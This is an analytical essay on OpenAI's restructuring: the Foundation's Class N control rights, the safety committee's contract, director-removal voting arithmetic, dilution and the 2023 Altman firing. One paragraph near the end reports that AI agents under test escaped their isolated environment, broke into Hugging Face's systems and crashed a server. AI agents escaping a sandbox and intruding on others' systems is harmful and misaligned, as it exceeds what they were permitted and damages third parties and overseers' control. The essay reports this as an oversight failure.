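The veto over a sale applies before the company signs an agreement, so a buyer cannot present the Foundation with a finished deal. It also covers more sales than stockholders normally vote on. Delaware law gives stockholders a vote when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, while the Foundation can block a sale of assets that are merely "material". Which assets are material could be disputed in a company worth more than $1 trillion.

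The ban on harmful changes to the certificate closes a gap in Delaware law. A state statute gives a class of stock a separate vote on an amendment that harms its special rights. But a company can sometimes remove those rights by merging with a shell company and adopting a new certificate without them, and the statutory vote does not apply to such a merger. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court let preferred stockholders vote on one because their certificate covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". OpenAI's certificate has similar wording.

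The word "disproportionately" leaves some room for dispute. Suppose the company moved important decisions from the board to the chief executive. The Foundation would still appoint the whole board, but the board would decide less. The company could argue that the change affected every stockholder equally. The Foundation could answer that it lost the most, because its control depends on the powers of the directors it appoints. The Foundation's argument seems stronger, though a court might have to settle the question.

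The company does not need the Foundation's written approval to borrow money, replace its chief executive, sign a military contract or list on a stock exchange, unless the transaction also involves one of the six listed actions. It also does not need approval to sell ordinary shares that carry no vote on directors. The Class N stock therefore protects the Foundation's powers from dilution, but not its percentage of the company's value. To prevent a large share issue, the Foundation would have to rely on the directors it appointed.

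The Foundation keeps the six approval rights, like its power over directors, "as long as" it holds Class N stock. The memorandum's list does not make any of these rights depend on the Foundation's ordinary stake.

### The separate contract behind the safety committee

Aguilar and Bracy trace the Foundation's authority over safety decisions to the Class N stock as well. Under the memorandum, however, that authority comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company, which gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right.

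Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the whole business, so a committee of its board could oversee model releases directly. Now the committee is part of the Foundation, while the models belong to the company, which is a separate legal entity. A resolution of the Foundation's board binds only the Foundation, so the company has to agree by contract to follow the committee's decisions.

The memorandum requires the contract to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with its practice before the recapitalization. The committee's powers within the Foundation come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. Among other things, the committee can demand safety measures or halt a release even when the release meets the company's own risk thresholds.

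OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed whether the contract was still in place or how it defines "safety and security". According to Aguilar and Bracy, the certificate does not define the phrase. The committee can clearly stop the release of a dangerous model, but it is much less clear whether the committee could stop the company from training one, using it internally or signing a contract to supply it to an army.

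The memorandum does not make the committee's authority to halt releases depend on a minimum ordinary stake or on the Class N stock. An ownership condition in the contract would be hard to reconcile with the promise that the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority. But the evidence here is weaker than for the Class N rights, because no outside lawyer appears to have published a reading of the contract.

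The contract may also be easier to change than the certificate, because the two parties can normally amend it by agreement, and nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board in September 2026. OpenAI must promptly send California's attorney general a copy of any material amendment. The Foundation must also give him advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

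The company supplies the Foundation with free staff and technology under another agreement. The memorandum provides that this agreement cannot end without the Foundation's written consent. The memorandum has no such provision for the safety contract, although the contract itself may contain one.

In practice, the Foundation relies on its Class N stock to enforce the safety contract. If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could sue, but it could also use the stock to remove the directors responsible, probably much sooner than a court would rule. Without the stock, the contract might remain in force, but the Foundation would lose its fastest means of enforcing it.

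### Whether the rights have a hidden limit

Special voting rights often expire on a set date or when the holder's stake falls below a threshold. For example, founders may lose their extra votes once they own less than 5% of the company. If OpenAI's certificate set such a threshold, dilution would threaten the Foundation's control, because an ordinary funding round or a large grant program could push its stake below that level.

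The Class N rights are very unlikely to require a minimum ownership stake. Under the memorandum, the rights last as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, and Bonta's agreement not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. A clause that ended the Foundation's control at, say, 15% would clearly have been material. Not For Private Gain looked for weaknesses in the structure, cited the certificate in detail, and warned that dilution of the 26% stake could make it easier for other stockholders to remove directors. It would very likely have mentioned a clause that ended the Foundation's power altogether.

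The same reasoning makes a fixed expiry date unlikely. Limits on transferring the Class N stock are harder to judge. Donovan mentions "compliance-oriented ownership restrictions" in the certificate but does not explain whom they restrict. The memorandum refers only to the Foundation giving up the stock, so it does not show whether the stock's rights would pass to a buyer or lapse on a sale.

| Right | Legal basis | Condition stated in the memorandum |
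|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors | Certificate | The Foundation holds Class N stock |
| Remove directors | Certificate | The Foundation holds Class N stock |
| Approve six company actions | Certificate, Article IV | The Foundation holds Class N stock |
| Approve safety decisions | Unpublished contract | None |
| Receive free staff and technology | Unpublished contract | The Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission |

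### If the Foundation sold every ordinary share

Suppose the Foundation sold its entire ordinary stake at the $1.25 trillion valuation for $274 billion but kept the Class N stock and the warrant. The table assumes that the certificate has no hidden threshold and that the unpublished agreements contain no ownership condition.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it can appoint | All | All |
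| Company actions it can block | Six | Six |
| Safety committee's approval right | Yes | Yes |
| Free staff and technology from the company | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the ordinary stock | About 22% | None |
| Gain if the share price doubles | About $274 billion, plus a more valuable warrant | Only a more valuable warrant |
| Right to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit | Yes | No |

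After the sale, the Foundation could still replace the company's whole board. Other holders would own all of the ordinary stock but could elect directors only through any voting rights attached to Class B shares. The Foundation could become an ordinary stockholder again in 2040 through the warrant.

If the Foundation held only its Class N share, it would lose the votes on its ordinary shares, which now help it protect directors whom other stockholders want to remove. It would also lose the ability to sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Delaware allows such suits against a PBC's directors only if the stockholders suing together own at least 2% of the company's shares, worth about $25 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. A single Class N share would fall far short of that.

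After a listing, the threshold drops to 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The Foundation could then sell almost all its stock and keep the right to sue by holding $2 million of shares. This right matters less to the Foundation than to other stockholders, because the Foundation can replace directors who neglect the mission.

The cash from the sale could be a greater threat to the Foundation's control. If the Foundation put $274 billion into government bonds paying 4%, it would earn about $11 billion a year in interest. With that income, it would eventually need at least $1.2 billion a year in public donations to pass the public support test, and failing the test could make it a private foundation. So although a complete sale would leave the Class N rights intact under corporate law, it could endanger them under tax law.

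### How the Foundation could give up control

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to relinquish the Class N stock. If the usual simple-majority rule applies, six of the ten directors could approve doing so. They would have to act for the mission and its public beneficiaries, so they could not lawfully give up control just to please investors or raise the share price.

The Foundation could reach the same result by consenting to an amendment that removed its right to appoint directors, or by approving a sale of the company to an owner who wanted full control. In each case the Foundation has to agree, so other stockholders cannot take away the Class N rights by outvoting it.

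California's attorney general must receive 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a material cut in the Class N rights. The memorandum does not name relinquishment among the events that require notice. Surrendering the stock would probably require it anyway, because the surrender would end the Foundation's control of the company, and a change of control is the first event on the list. The Foundation could argue that surrender is its own decision, not "consent", but that argument is weak. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, also describes the notice as covering any restriction of the nonprofit's governance rights.

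The notice lets the attorney general review a deal before it closes. The Foundation must supply all the facts needed to evaluate the deal. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so the 21 days would not start if the Foundation left out a side agreement with an investor or the deal's price. The attorney general can also ask for more information.

The attorney general does not gain a veto, so after the 21 days the Foundation can go ahead unless he has persuaded it to wait or a court has ordered it to. The memorandum sends disputes over its terms to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and he also keeps his general power to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. Three weeks is enough time to ask a judge for an emergency order, but very little for a full investigation, given that Jennings needed a year to review the recapitalization.

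The attorney general would have a good case if the Foundation gave up control for nothing. Buyers normally pay extra for a controlling stake, so the charity would be giving something valuable to private stockholders. If the Foundation received more ordinary shares in exchange, the deal would be harder to challenge on price. The attorney general would then have to argue that no sum of money could replace the Foundation's power over safety, a much less familiar question for a court.

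Jennings has a similar right in Delaware, which the Delaware Department of Justice described as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". The two offices have already shown that they can influence such a decision without a veto. OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control while the plan was under review by Jennings. But their influence depends on who holds office. The California memorandum can end if both sides agree in writing, so a future attorney general could release the Foundation from it.

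### Whether the rights continue after a public offering

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed that the Class N rights will continue after the IPO. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm this in its first annual report on the mission, and to confirm that the safety committee's contract will also continue.

Companies usually adopt a new certificate of incorporation when they list, and their preferred stock often converts into common stock at the same time. If OpenAI's new certificate weakened the Class N rights, the Foundation would have to approve it in writing and notify the attorneys general first. The rights could end without either step only if the existing certificate already terminated them automatically on a listing.

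Such a clause is unlikely. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman first publicly raised a possible IPO in fall 2025, calling it the "most likely path" for the company. The attorneys general were finishing their negotiations with OpenAI at about that time. They would have had little reason to secure a right to appoint directors that would lapse within two years. A promise of control "so long as" the Foundation held its stock would also have been seriously misleading if an IPO was about to convert that stock.

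The Foundation would not have to give up control for OpenAI to go public. Anthropic went public with an independent trust that can appoint a majority of its directors, according to Stokel-Walker. American stock exchanges generally accept unequal voting rights that exist before a company lists, but they do not let a listed company take votes away from its public stockholders. If the Foundation's right to choose the board lapsed at the IPO, the exchange's rules would probably prevent OpenAI from restoring it.

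The safety contract is less certain to survive a public listing. Going public does not normally cancel a company's contracts, but this one could contain a clause that ends it or requires new terms if OpenAI lists. The company could also ask the Foundation to narrow the committee's approval power right before the offering, so that investors would worry less about a halted release.

The IPO prospectus should resolve most of these questions. OpenAI must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and must attach the certificate that will apply after the listing. It must also file contracts material to its business, which would probably include one that lets another organization stop a model release. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has asked the SEC to make sure OpenAI fully discloses these governance risks. But the Foundation's consent to any change may already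 be final when the prospectus appears, so the attorneys general could learn of it before the public does.

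## Where votes on ordinary shares still affect control

The Class N stock lets the Foundation choose the company's directors, but it does not stop other stockholders from removing some of them. Ordinary shares also carry votes on mergers and on changes to the certificate of incorporation, and stockholders of a public benefit corporation must hold a minimum stake to sue over its public benefit. A smaller ordinary stake can therefore reduce the Foundation's influence even while it keeps its Class N rights.

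Article V of the certificate lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not amended the certificate between the recapitalization and September 2026, so the October 2025 terms still applied then.

### Whose votes count toward the two thirds

Two groups of lawyers cite the same paragraph of the certificate but describe the vote to remove directors differently. Not For Private Gain describes a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders and treats the Foundation's 26% as an obstacle to removal. The 26% is an obstacle only if the Foundation can vote its ordinary shares against the removal. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, describe a vote requiring two thirds of the voting power of the shares that the Foundation does not hold.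 If they are right, the Foundation's ordinary shares never protected its directors, so dilution takes no protection away.

Fried and Reiter are more likely to be right. Their description is more specific and fits better with another clause they cite, which gives the holder of the Class N share a majority of the votes in director elections. If those votes also counted in a removal, other stockholders could never reach two thirds without the Foundation, so the power would be useless to them. The removal clause must therefore exclude at least the Class N votes, most simply by excluding every share the Foundation holds. But it could exclude the Class N votes alone, so the calculations below cover both readings.

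The two-thirds threshold for removing a director is very probably a fraction of all eligible shares, not of the votes cast. Fried and Reiter write of the "holders of two-thirds of the voting power", and Delaware's default rule for removing directors also counts every share entitled to vote. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against removal. This would matter more after an IPO, because many small investors never vote. If 75% of the eligible shares were voted, about 89% of those would have to support removal.

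Neither description mentions a need to prove misconduct. The Foundation fills the empty seat, and Fried and Reiter note that it can do so immediately.

### How much support a removal needs

If the Foundation's shares count and it votes them all against a removal, the other holders have to supply the whole two thirds:

support needed among other holders = (2/3) / (1 − Foundation's stake)

Without the Foundation's support, a two-thirds vote requires about 90% of all the other shares if the Foundation holds 26%, about 85% at today's 22%, and 74% if its stake falls to 10%. The Foundation has never been able to block such a vote alone, because that takes more than one third of the shares. It was about 7 percentage points short in October 2025 and is now about 11 points short.

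If the Foundation's shares do not count, a removal always needs two thirds of the other holders' shares, whatever the Foundation owns.

The table also shows the percentage support needed among the remaining holders if Microsoft votes against the removal. The first row uses Microsoft's October 2025 stake of 27%. The other rows use 22.8%, which assumes that Microsoft has neither bought nor sold shares since then.

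| Foundation's stake | Foundation's shares count | Foundation's shares count, Microsoft opposed | Foundation's shares excluded | Foundation's shares excluded, Microsoft opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 90% | Impossible | 67% | Impossible |
| 22% | 85% | Impossible | 67% | 94% |
| 10% | 74% | 99% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 70% | 92% | 67% | 88% |
| None | 67% | 86% | 67% | 86% |

If the Foundation's shares count in the vote, the Foundation and Microsoft can together block any removal. New share issues would dilute both of them, so they would lose this joint veto once the Foundation's stake fell to about 16%. If the Foundation's stake fell only because it sold shares, and Microsoft kept its own, the veto would last until the Foundation's stake reached about 11%.

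Among shares not held by the Foundation, dilution has mainly reduced Microsoft's voting power. In October 2025 Microsoft held 36.5% of those shares, more than the third it needs to block any removal by itself. After the March round and the current one, it holds about 29%, so it can no longer block a removal alone.

Employees could also help the Foundation, but OpenAI has not published how much stock they hold. If they owned 10% of the company and all opposed a removal, and the Foundation held 22%, holders of 98% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favor if the Foundation's shares count, or 76% if they do not.

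These diluted percentages include promised shares that have not been issued and cannot vote yet. If 8% of the diluted total were still unissued, the Foundation would have almost 24% of the actual votes rather than 22%. Microsoft's position is more sensitive to the number of unissued shares. If about 10% of the total were unissued, Microsoft would still hold a third of the votes outside the Foundation and could block a removal.

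The Foundation could not rely on Microsoft or OpenAI's employees in a dispute over Sam Altman. When the nonprofit's board fired him in November 2023, Microsoft offered him a job, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. If the Foundation's shares do not count, holders of about 52% of the whole company could remove directors. Microsoft and SoftBank together hold about 36%, so they would need another 16% from employees and other investors. Such a coalition is plausible if most investors believe the Foundation is destroying the company, but unlikely in an ordinary disagreement over strategy.

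### A contest over three years

Suppose such a coalition wants to replace the whole board. The company had nine directors in September 2026, so stockholders could remove at most three in any twelve months. This cap is based on the total number of seats, including vacant ones, so a resignation would not lower it, but cutting the board to eight seats would lower it to two.

| Time of the vote | Directors removed | Original directors left | Seats filled by the Foundation's choices after it appoints replacements |
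|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| One year later | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Two years later | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The stockholders could remove all nine original directors in a little over two years, but by the third year they would still not have chosen any director. The Foundation's board picks the replacements, and stockholders have no vote on who sits on that board. A director removed from the company's board could stay on the Foundation's board and help choose a successor. Each removal would also reduce the overlap between the two boards, which critics of the structure want.

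The Foundation might also be able to reappoint the same people. Neither published description of the clause mentions a ban, and Delaware law does not generally impose one. But reappointing them would openly defy the holders of two thirds of the voting shares, and the Foundation would probably prefer new candidates who shared its views.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the shareholders' power to remove directors has "little bite". That is right about long-run control of the board, but a removal could still affect a single decision. If directors were split 5 to 4 in favor of delaying a product, removing three of the five would leave a board that opposed the delay by 4 to 2. To prevent this, the Foundation would have to appoint replacements before the remaining directors met. Gathering support from two thirds of the eligible shares takes time, so the Foundation would usually have some warning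 and could choose the replacements in advance.

The same tactic could briefly protect Altman from being fired. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Elon Musk. Schizer found that the company's bylaws require a vote of two thirds of its nonemployee directors to fire the chief executive. Altman is the only employee on the board, so six of the other eight directors would have to vote against him. If exactly six favored firing him and stockholders removed three of them, only three of the remaining five would favor it, short of two thirds. The Foundation could restore the two-thirds majority by appointing three directors who also favored firing him.

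Threatening to remove directors may be more useful to investors than an actual vote. Good candidates may not want a seat they could lose within a year in a public fight, and the Foundation might offer investors a say in its next appointments to end a removal campaign. The law limits what the Foundation can concede, because it must use its appointment power for the mission. Fried and Reiter think the attorneys general could apparently intervene if it appointed directors who acted against the mission.

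Investors may still use their power to remove directors because they have few alternatives. The certificate protects directors from liability when they consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, so investors who lose money because directors delayed a model for safety or security reasons would have little chance in court. A removal vote at least lets them punish the directors responsible. The Foundation would lose experienced people and some bargaining power, but investors would not gain control of the board.

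The one-third cap is the more important protection for the Foundation. Without it, stockholders could remove all nine directors at once, then remove their replacements. Not For Private Gain warns that this would in theory cancel the Foundation's power to appoint directors. The company would probably need the Foundation's written approval to abolish the cap, because abolishing it would disproportionately harm the Foundation as the Class N holder.

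### Class B stock issued in acquisitions

The company normally needs the Foundation's written approval to issue stock that can vote on directors, except when it uses Class B common stock to buy another business. The California Attorney General's memorandum exempts Class B shares issued "in connection with any acquisition transaction or similar transaction". It also exempts the authorization of more Class B shares, so the Foundation cannot use this approval right to cap their number. The exemption does not cover Class B shares sold for cash in a funding round. But "similar transaction" is vague and might cover a partnership in which the other company receives stock.

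Class B stock almost certainly carries a vote on directors, because otherwise the memorandum would not need to exempt it. This vote is compatible with the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors because a clause gives the Class N holder a majority of the votes in director elections. In a normal Delaware election, whoever has more than half of the votes can fill every seat, so Class B holders can vote for their own candidates but cannot elect them, however many shares the company issues. They could win a seat only if the certificate allowed cumulative voting, which lets holders concentrate all their votes on one candidate, and that would be inconsistent with the Foundation's exclusive right to appoint.

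Class B shares could have more influence on a removal. Suppose the company, valued at $1.25 trillion, bought a business with $125 billion of Class B stock that carried one vote per share. The sellers would own about 9% of the enlarged company and 11% of the shares the Foundation doesn't hold. The Foundation's stake would fall from 21.9% to 19.9%. If the Foundation's shares count in a removal vote, the support needed among other holders would fall from 85% to 83%.

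A purchase of that size would be exceptional, and the Foundation's appointees would have to approve it, so outsiders could not use the exemption to take control on their own. Giving up the Class N share would be much more dangerous for the Foundation, because it would lose its automatic majority and Class B holders could then help elect the board.

### Mergers and changes to the certificate

Under Delaware law, stockholders vote on most mergers involving their company, the sale of substantially all its assets, its dissolution and most amendments to its certificate of incorporation. These actions usually require a majority of all shares entitled to vote. The board must also approve them, so stockholders cannot force through a merger that the Foundation's appointees reject.

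The table shows the percentage of support that a proposal must exceed among other holders. These percentages hold if all ordinary and preferred shares vote together with one vote each, and if the Class N majority applies only to director elections.

| Foundation's stake | To pass a proposal the Foundation opposes | To pass a proposal the Foundation supports |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 68% | 32% |
| 22% | 64% | 36% |
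| 10% | 56% | 44% |
| 5% | 53% | 47% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

The Foundation would need half of the shares to block these proposals with its ordinary votes alone, and it has never held that many. Together with Microsoft, it held 53% in October 2025. The March round probably diluted the Foundation below about 24.5%, the point at which their combined stake fell under 50%. They now hold about 45% on the diluted count.

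Losing that joint majority barely weakens the Foundation's defenses, because its Class N rights already let it veto the most threatening proposals, including a sale of the company. The sale veto covers what the memorandum calls a "Deemed Liquidation Event". In start-ups, this term usually includes a merger that leaves the existing stockholders with less than half of the combined company.

It would probably not include a merger in which OpenAI's stockholders kept a clear majority. The Foundation would then depend mainly on the directors it had appointed. Its ordinary votes might not help, because a company can often buy another through a subsidiary without a vote of its own stockholders. After an IPO, American stock exchanges would generally require a vote if OpenAI issued new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing stock to pay for an acquisition.

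Dilution matters more when the Foundation wants to change the certificate. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles separate from the certificate, commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival. Not For Private Gain notes that this commitment would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally. The Foundation can appoint directors who favor adding it to the certificate, but it cannot pass the amendment without other stockholders. At a 26% stake, it needed support from about a third of their shares, and Microsoft alone could have supplied it. At 22%, Microsoft's support is no longer enough on the diluted count, and at 10% the Foundation would need 44% of the other shares. Investors have little reason to vote for a rule that might require their company to help a competitor.

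The Foundation's chances of strengthening its protections therefore fall as its stake shrinks. If it wants better protections in the certificate, it should seek them before or during the IPO. The company will probably have to ask stockholders to approve a new certificate then anyway, and investors who want the listing will have a reason to compromise.

### Suing over the public benefit

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders can sue a private PBC's directors over the public benefit only if they hold at least 2% of its shares on the day they file. The Foundation could no longer sue alone if its stake fell below 2%, but it could still join with other holders to reach that level.

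The Foundation's stake is unlikely to fall below the 2% threshold before the company lists. Even if the Foundation sold 10% of its holding every year and the company's new shares made up 5% of the total each year, the stake would take about 15 years to fall from 21.9% to 2%. It would fall below the threshold soon only if the Foundation deliberately sold almost all of its shares.

The 2% threshold is a much greater obstacle for others who might want to defend the mission. Even Amazon would hold only about 1.8% if it had paid just the unconditional $15 billion of its investment. The known holders above 2%, such as Microsoft and SoftBank, invested mainly to make money and would have little reason to sue the company for being too profitable. Before an IPO, the Foundation is therefore the only large stockholder likely to sue for the sake of the mission.

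A listing would lower the threshold for suing to $2 million of stock. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, that is about 0.00016% of the company, which a small charity or a group of private investors could buy.

Such a case would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), an 80,000 Hours interview with Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, argues that a stockholder suit over a safety decision that favored profit is more likely to succeed than it would be at an ordinary PBC, because the certificate puts the mission first on safety questions. This is persuasive because a judge can apply a ban on considering profit more easily than a general duty to balance three interests.

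A stockholder with a single share might be able to sue over the certificate's safety rule despite the minimum holding. Section 367 sets that minimum for suits over the directors' duty to balance, and the stockholder could argue that it does not apply to the safety rule, which forbids directors to balance at all. The company would reply that the rule is part of its public benefit and that the legislature wanted to keep small holders from bringing such cases. Until a court decides the question, a stockholder who wants to sue over safety while OpenAI is private would run much less risk of dismissal with 2% of the shares.

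## Whether a Foundation with a small stake would keep and use its control

Even if the Foundation sold nearly all its ordinary shares, it could still choose the company's directors, which would give it great power over a business in which it had little money invested. Corporate law scholars have long distrusted this arrangement when the controller is a founder or a family. A charity is supposed to be different because it cannot keep the gains for itself, but the people who run it have careers and investments of their own.

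### The usual case against controllers who own little

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2018) makes this argument about companies in which one holder has a majority of the votes but less than 15% of the equity. The Foundation still has about 22%. If it sold 5% of its holding each year and new shares made up 3% of the total each year, its stake would fall below 15% in a little under five years.

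People who run companies usually face one of two pressures. Where ownership is scattered, stockholders can replace bad managers, or a buyer can take over the company and do it for them. A majority owner is safe from removal but pays for most of the damage that a bad decision causes. A controller with a small stake escapes both pressures. Such a controller comes out ahead from a harmful decision whenever:

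private benefit > controller's stake × loss to the company

Suppose a decision would give the controller a private benefit of $100 million. A controller with 25% of the equity will avoid the decision if it costs the company more than $400 million. With only 5%, the controller will find it attractive until the loss reaches $2 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that the harm grows in two ways as the stake shrinks, because more bad decisions become tempting and the worst of them do more damage.

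People who control a company can benefit privately by staying on as chief executive, doing business with other firms they own, or turning down a good takeover offer. The Foundation's benefit from a costly decision should be progress on its mission, which also benefits the public. This difference matters morally, but it doesn't change how the financial loss is divided. If the Foundation owned 5% and halted a release at a cost to stockholders of $100 billion, the other stockholders would still bear $95 billion of the loss.

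OpenAI's investors accepted this for safety and security decisions when they bought the stock, because the certificate requires the company's directors to disregard stockholders' financial interests in such decisions. Bebchuk and Kastiel would count the result as a distortion, but here it is part of the design. Their worry applies better to the rest of the business, where a smaller stake would make it more tempting for the Foundation to do good with other investors' money. If the Foundation wanted the company to give charities $10 billion of free computing, and the computing cost the company that much to provide, the Foundation would bear about $2.2 billion of the cost at its present stake and $500 million at 5%.

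### What a halted release would cost the Foundation

A halt to the release that lowered the company's value by $100 billion would have cost the Foundation $26 billion at its original 26% stake, slightly more than the $25 billion it has promised to give away. At a 5% stake, it would cost the Foundation $5 billion. If the directors made the decision by comparing the halt with the grants this money could fund, they would halt the release only if they thought doing so would do more good than grants equal to the Foundation's loss.

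A smaller percentage therefore does reduce what the Foundation would lose by being cautious, but how much depends on why the percentage fell. The table shows the Foundation's loss if halting a release cut the company's value by 8%, or $100 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. The calculation excludes the warrant and assumes that the Foundation's only assets are OpenAI shares and any sale proceeds it has kept.

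| | Foundation's stake | Company's valuation | Foundation's loss | Loss as a share of its wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% | $500 billion | $10 billion | 8% |
| November 2026 | 21.9% | $1.25 trillion | $22 billion | 8% |
| After selling down to 5% and keeping the proceeds | 5% | $1.25 trillion | $5 billion | 2% |
| After selling down to 5% and giving the proceeds away | 5% | $1.25 trillion | $5 billion | 8% |

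The Foundation's percentage stake fell between the first two rows, but the same setback would cost it twice as much in the second because the share price more than doubled. Dilution at rising prices doesn't free a charity from its financial interest in the company, but selling shares does, especially if the charity puts the money into something else.

Even losing $22 billion should not sway a board that thinks only about grants. The Foundation would have about $252 billion left, enough for more than 160 years at the recent pace of grant approvals. It nominally has a financial conflict, but losing a twelfth of its fortune would hardly change what it can do this decade.

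OpenAI sees the link between the Foundation's wealth and the company's value as a strength, saying that ordinary equity aligns long-term incentives "around impact and growth". That is reasonable for most decisions, since a charity that shares in the company's losses has a reason to avoid waste. The argument is poor for safety decisions, where growth and impact can conflict and the company's certificate bars consideration of stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's directors could still tell themselves that losing grant money harms the mission. A smaller stake would weaken that excuse, though the warrant would preserve some of the incentive after a sale.

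### Whether a large stake makes the Foundation watch more closely

The other half of the argument favors a large stake, because an owner with a lot to lose has a reason to read the accounts and question the managers. But the Foundation would have to sell almost all of its stake before close oversight stopped being worth its cost. If OpenAI Group wasted $1 billion, the Foundation would lose about $220 million today, $50 million at a 5% stake and $10 million at 1%. Even $10 million would pay for a capable team of analysts for a year or more.

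The Foundation's large stake has not produced much visible oversight. In September 2026 its ordinary shares were worth about $190 billion at the March valuation, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by then that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired several people for grants and operations. The members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are part-time directors. Some company employees may help the committee without any announcement, but the committee would then depend on the people it is supposed to check.

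At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, whom the Foundation does not need to employ to oversee the company. Still, the description is strange because the Foundation has a committee that can halt a release.

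AI models can do damage before anyone has to decide whether to release them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

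It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying a TechCrunch report, wrote in September that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. The Foundation had an enormous financial reason to prevent an accident of this kind, but it still needed staff who could see what was happening, so a stake of 5% would probably have made no difference.

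### The same people on both boards

The Foundation's directors make its decisions, and most of them also sit on the company's board. The incentive argument overlooks this by treating the Foundation as a single person with a single financial interest. A director who personally owns no OpenAI stock loses no money when the Foundation's shares fall in value, whether the Foundation owns 26% or 5% of the company. Such a director may care much more about the company's reputation, colleagues on its board, or another business that deals with OpenAI.

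The overlap has changed little since the recapitalization:

| 2026 | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Only on the Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 8 | 7 | Kolter |
| End of July | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
| From 9 September | 11 | 9 | Kolter and Paul Christiano |

OpenAI says that sharing directors helps "to avoid fragmented governance". Shared directors do help the Foundation know what the company is planning, because they attend the company's board meetings. But Kolter and Christiano can attend those meetings as non-voting observers, so the Foundation could get much of the same information without sharing directors.

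The same group of lawyers warned in its Not For Private Gain statement of November 2025 that the power to hire and fire the company's directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company. They added that even conscientious people would struggle to keep the two roles apart. The voting arithmetic supports them. If a simple majority decides, a motion to remove a company director needs six of the Foundation's eleven votes. Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four people who also sit on the company's board, possibly including the director facing removal.

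In August the OpenAI Foundation described itself as a separate corporation that "operates independently" of the company. That may be fair for its grants, which have their own staff, but it is hard to accept for its control of the company, because nine of the eleven directors serve on both boards and would be supervising themselves. The attorneys general require these shared directors to take annual training on their two sets of duties. The training may help them recognize a conflict, but it does not give anyone else a vote.

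Some directors also have outside interests of the kind that worries Bebchuk and Kastiel. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal with the attorneys general, describes OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, head Nubank and the bank BNY. The OpenAI Foundation praised their record of "disciplined governance", while Not For Private Gain objects that both banks are significant OpenAI customers.

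A director who owns shares in an OpenAI supplier could benefit privately from the supplier's contracts with OpenAI, though the shares do not prove that OpenAI paid too much. If OpenAI overpaid the supplier by $1 billion, the Foundation would bear about $220 million of the loss today and almost nothing after selling its shares, while the director would gain in both cases. Selling the shares would therefore remove one of the Foundation's reasons to object, so independent review of such contracts matters more as the stake shrinks.

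### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit used full legal control while holding very little equity. Its board managed the whole business, but the nonprofit's capped stake was reportedly about 2%, worth around $1.7 billion at the $86 billion valuation investors were then offering for employees' shares.

On 17 November, four of the board's six members fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were D'Angelo, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology executive Tasha McCauley. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat and no vote on the decision.

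Within days the board was losing control of the company. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and almost all the staff, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, the board had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The staff also had money at stake, because the planned sale of their shares was now in doubt.

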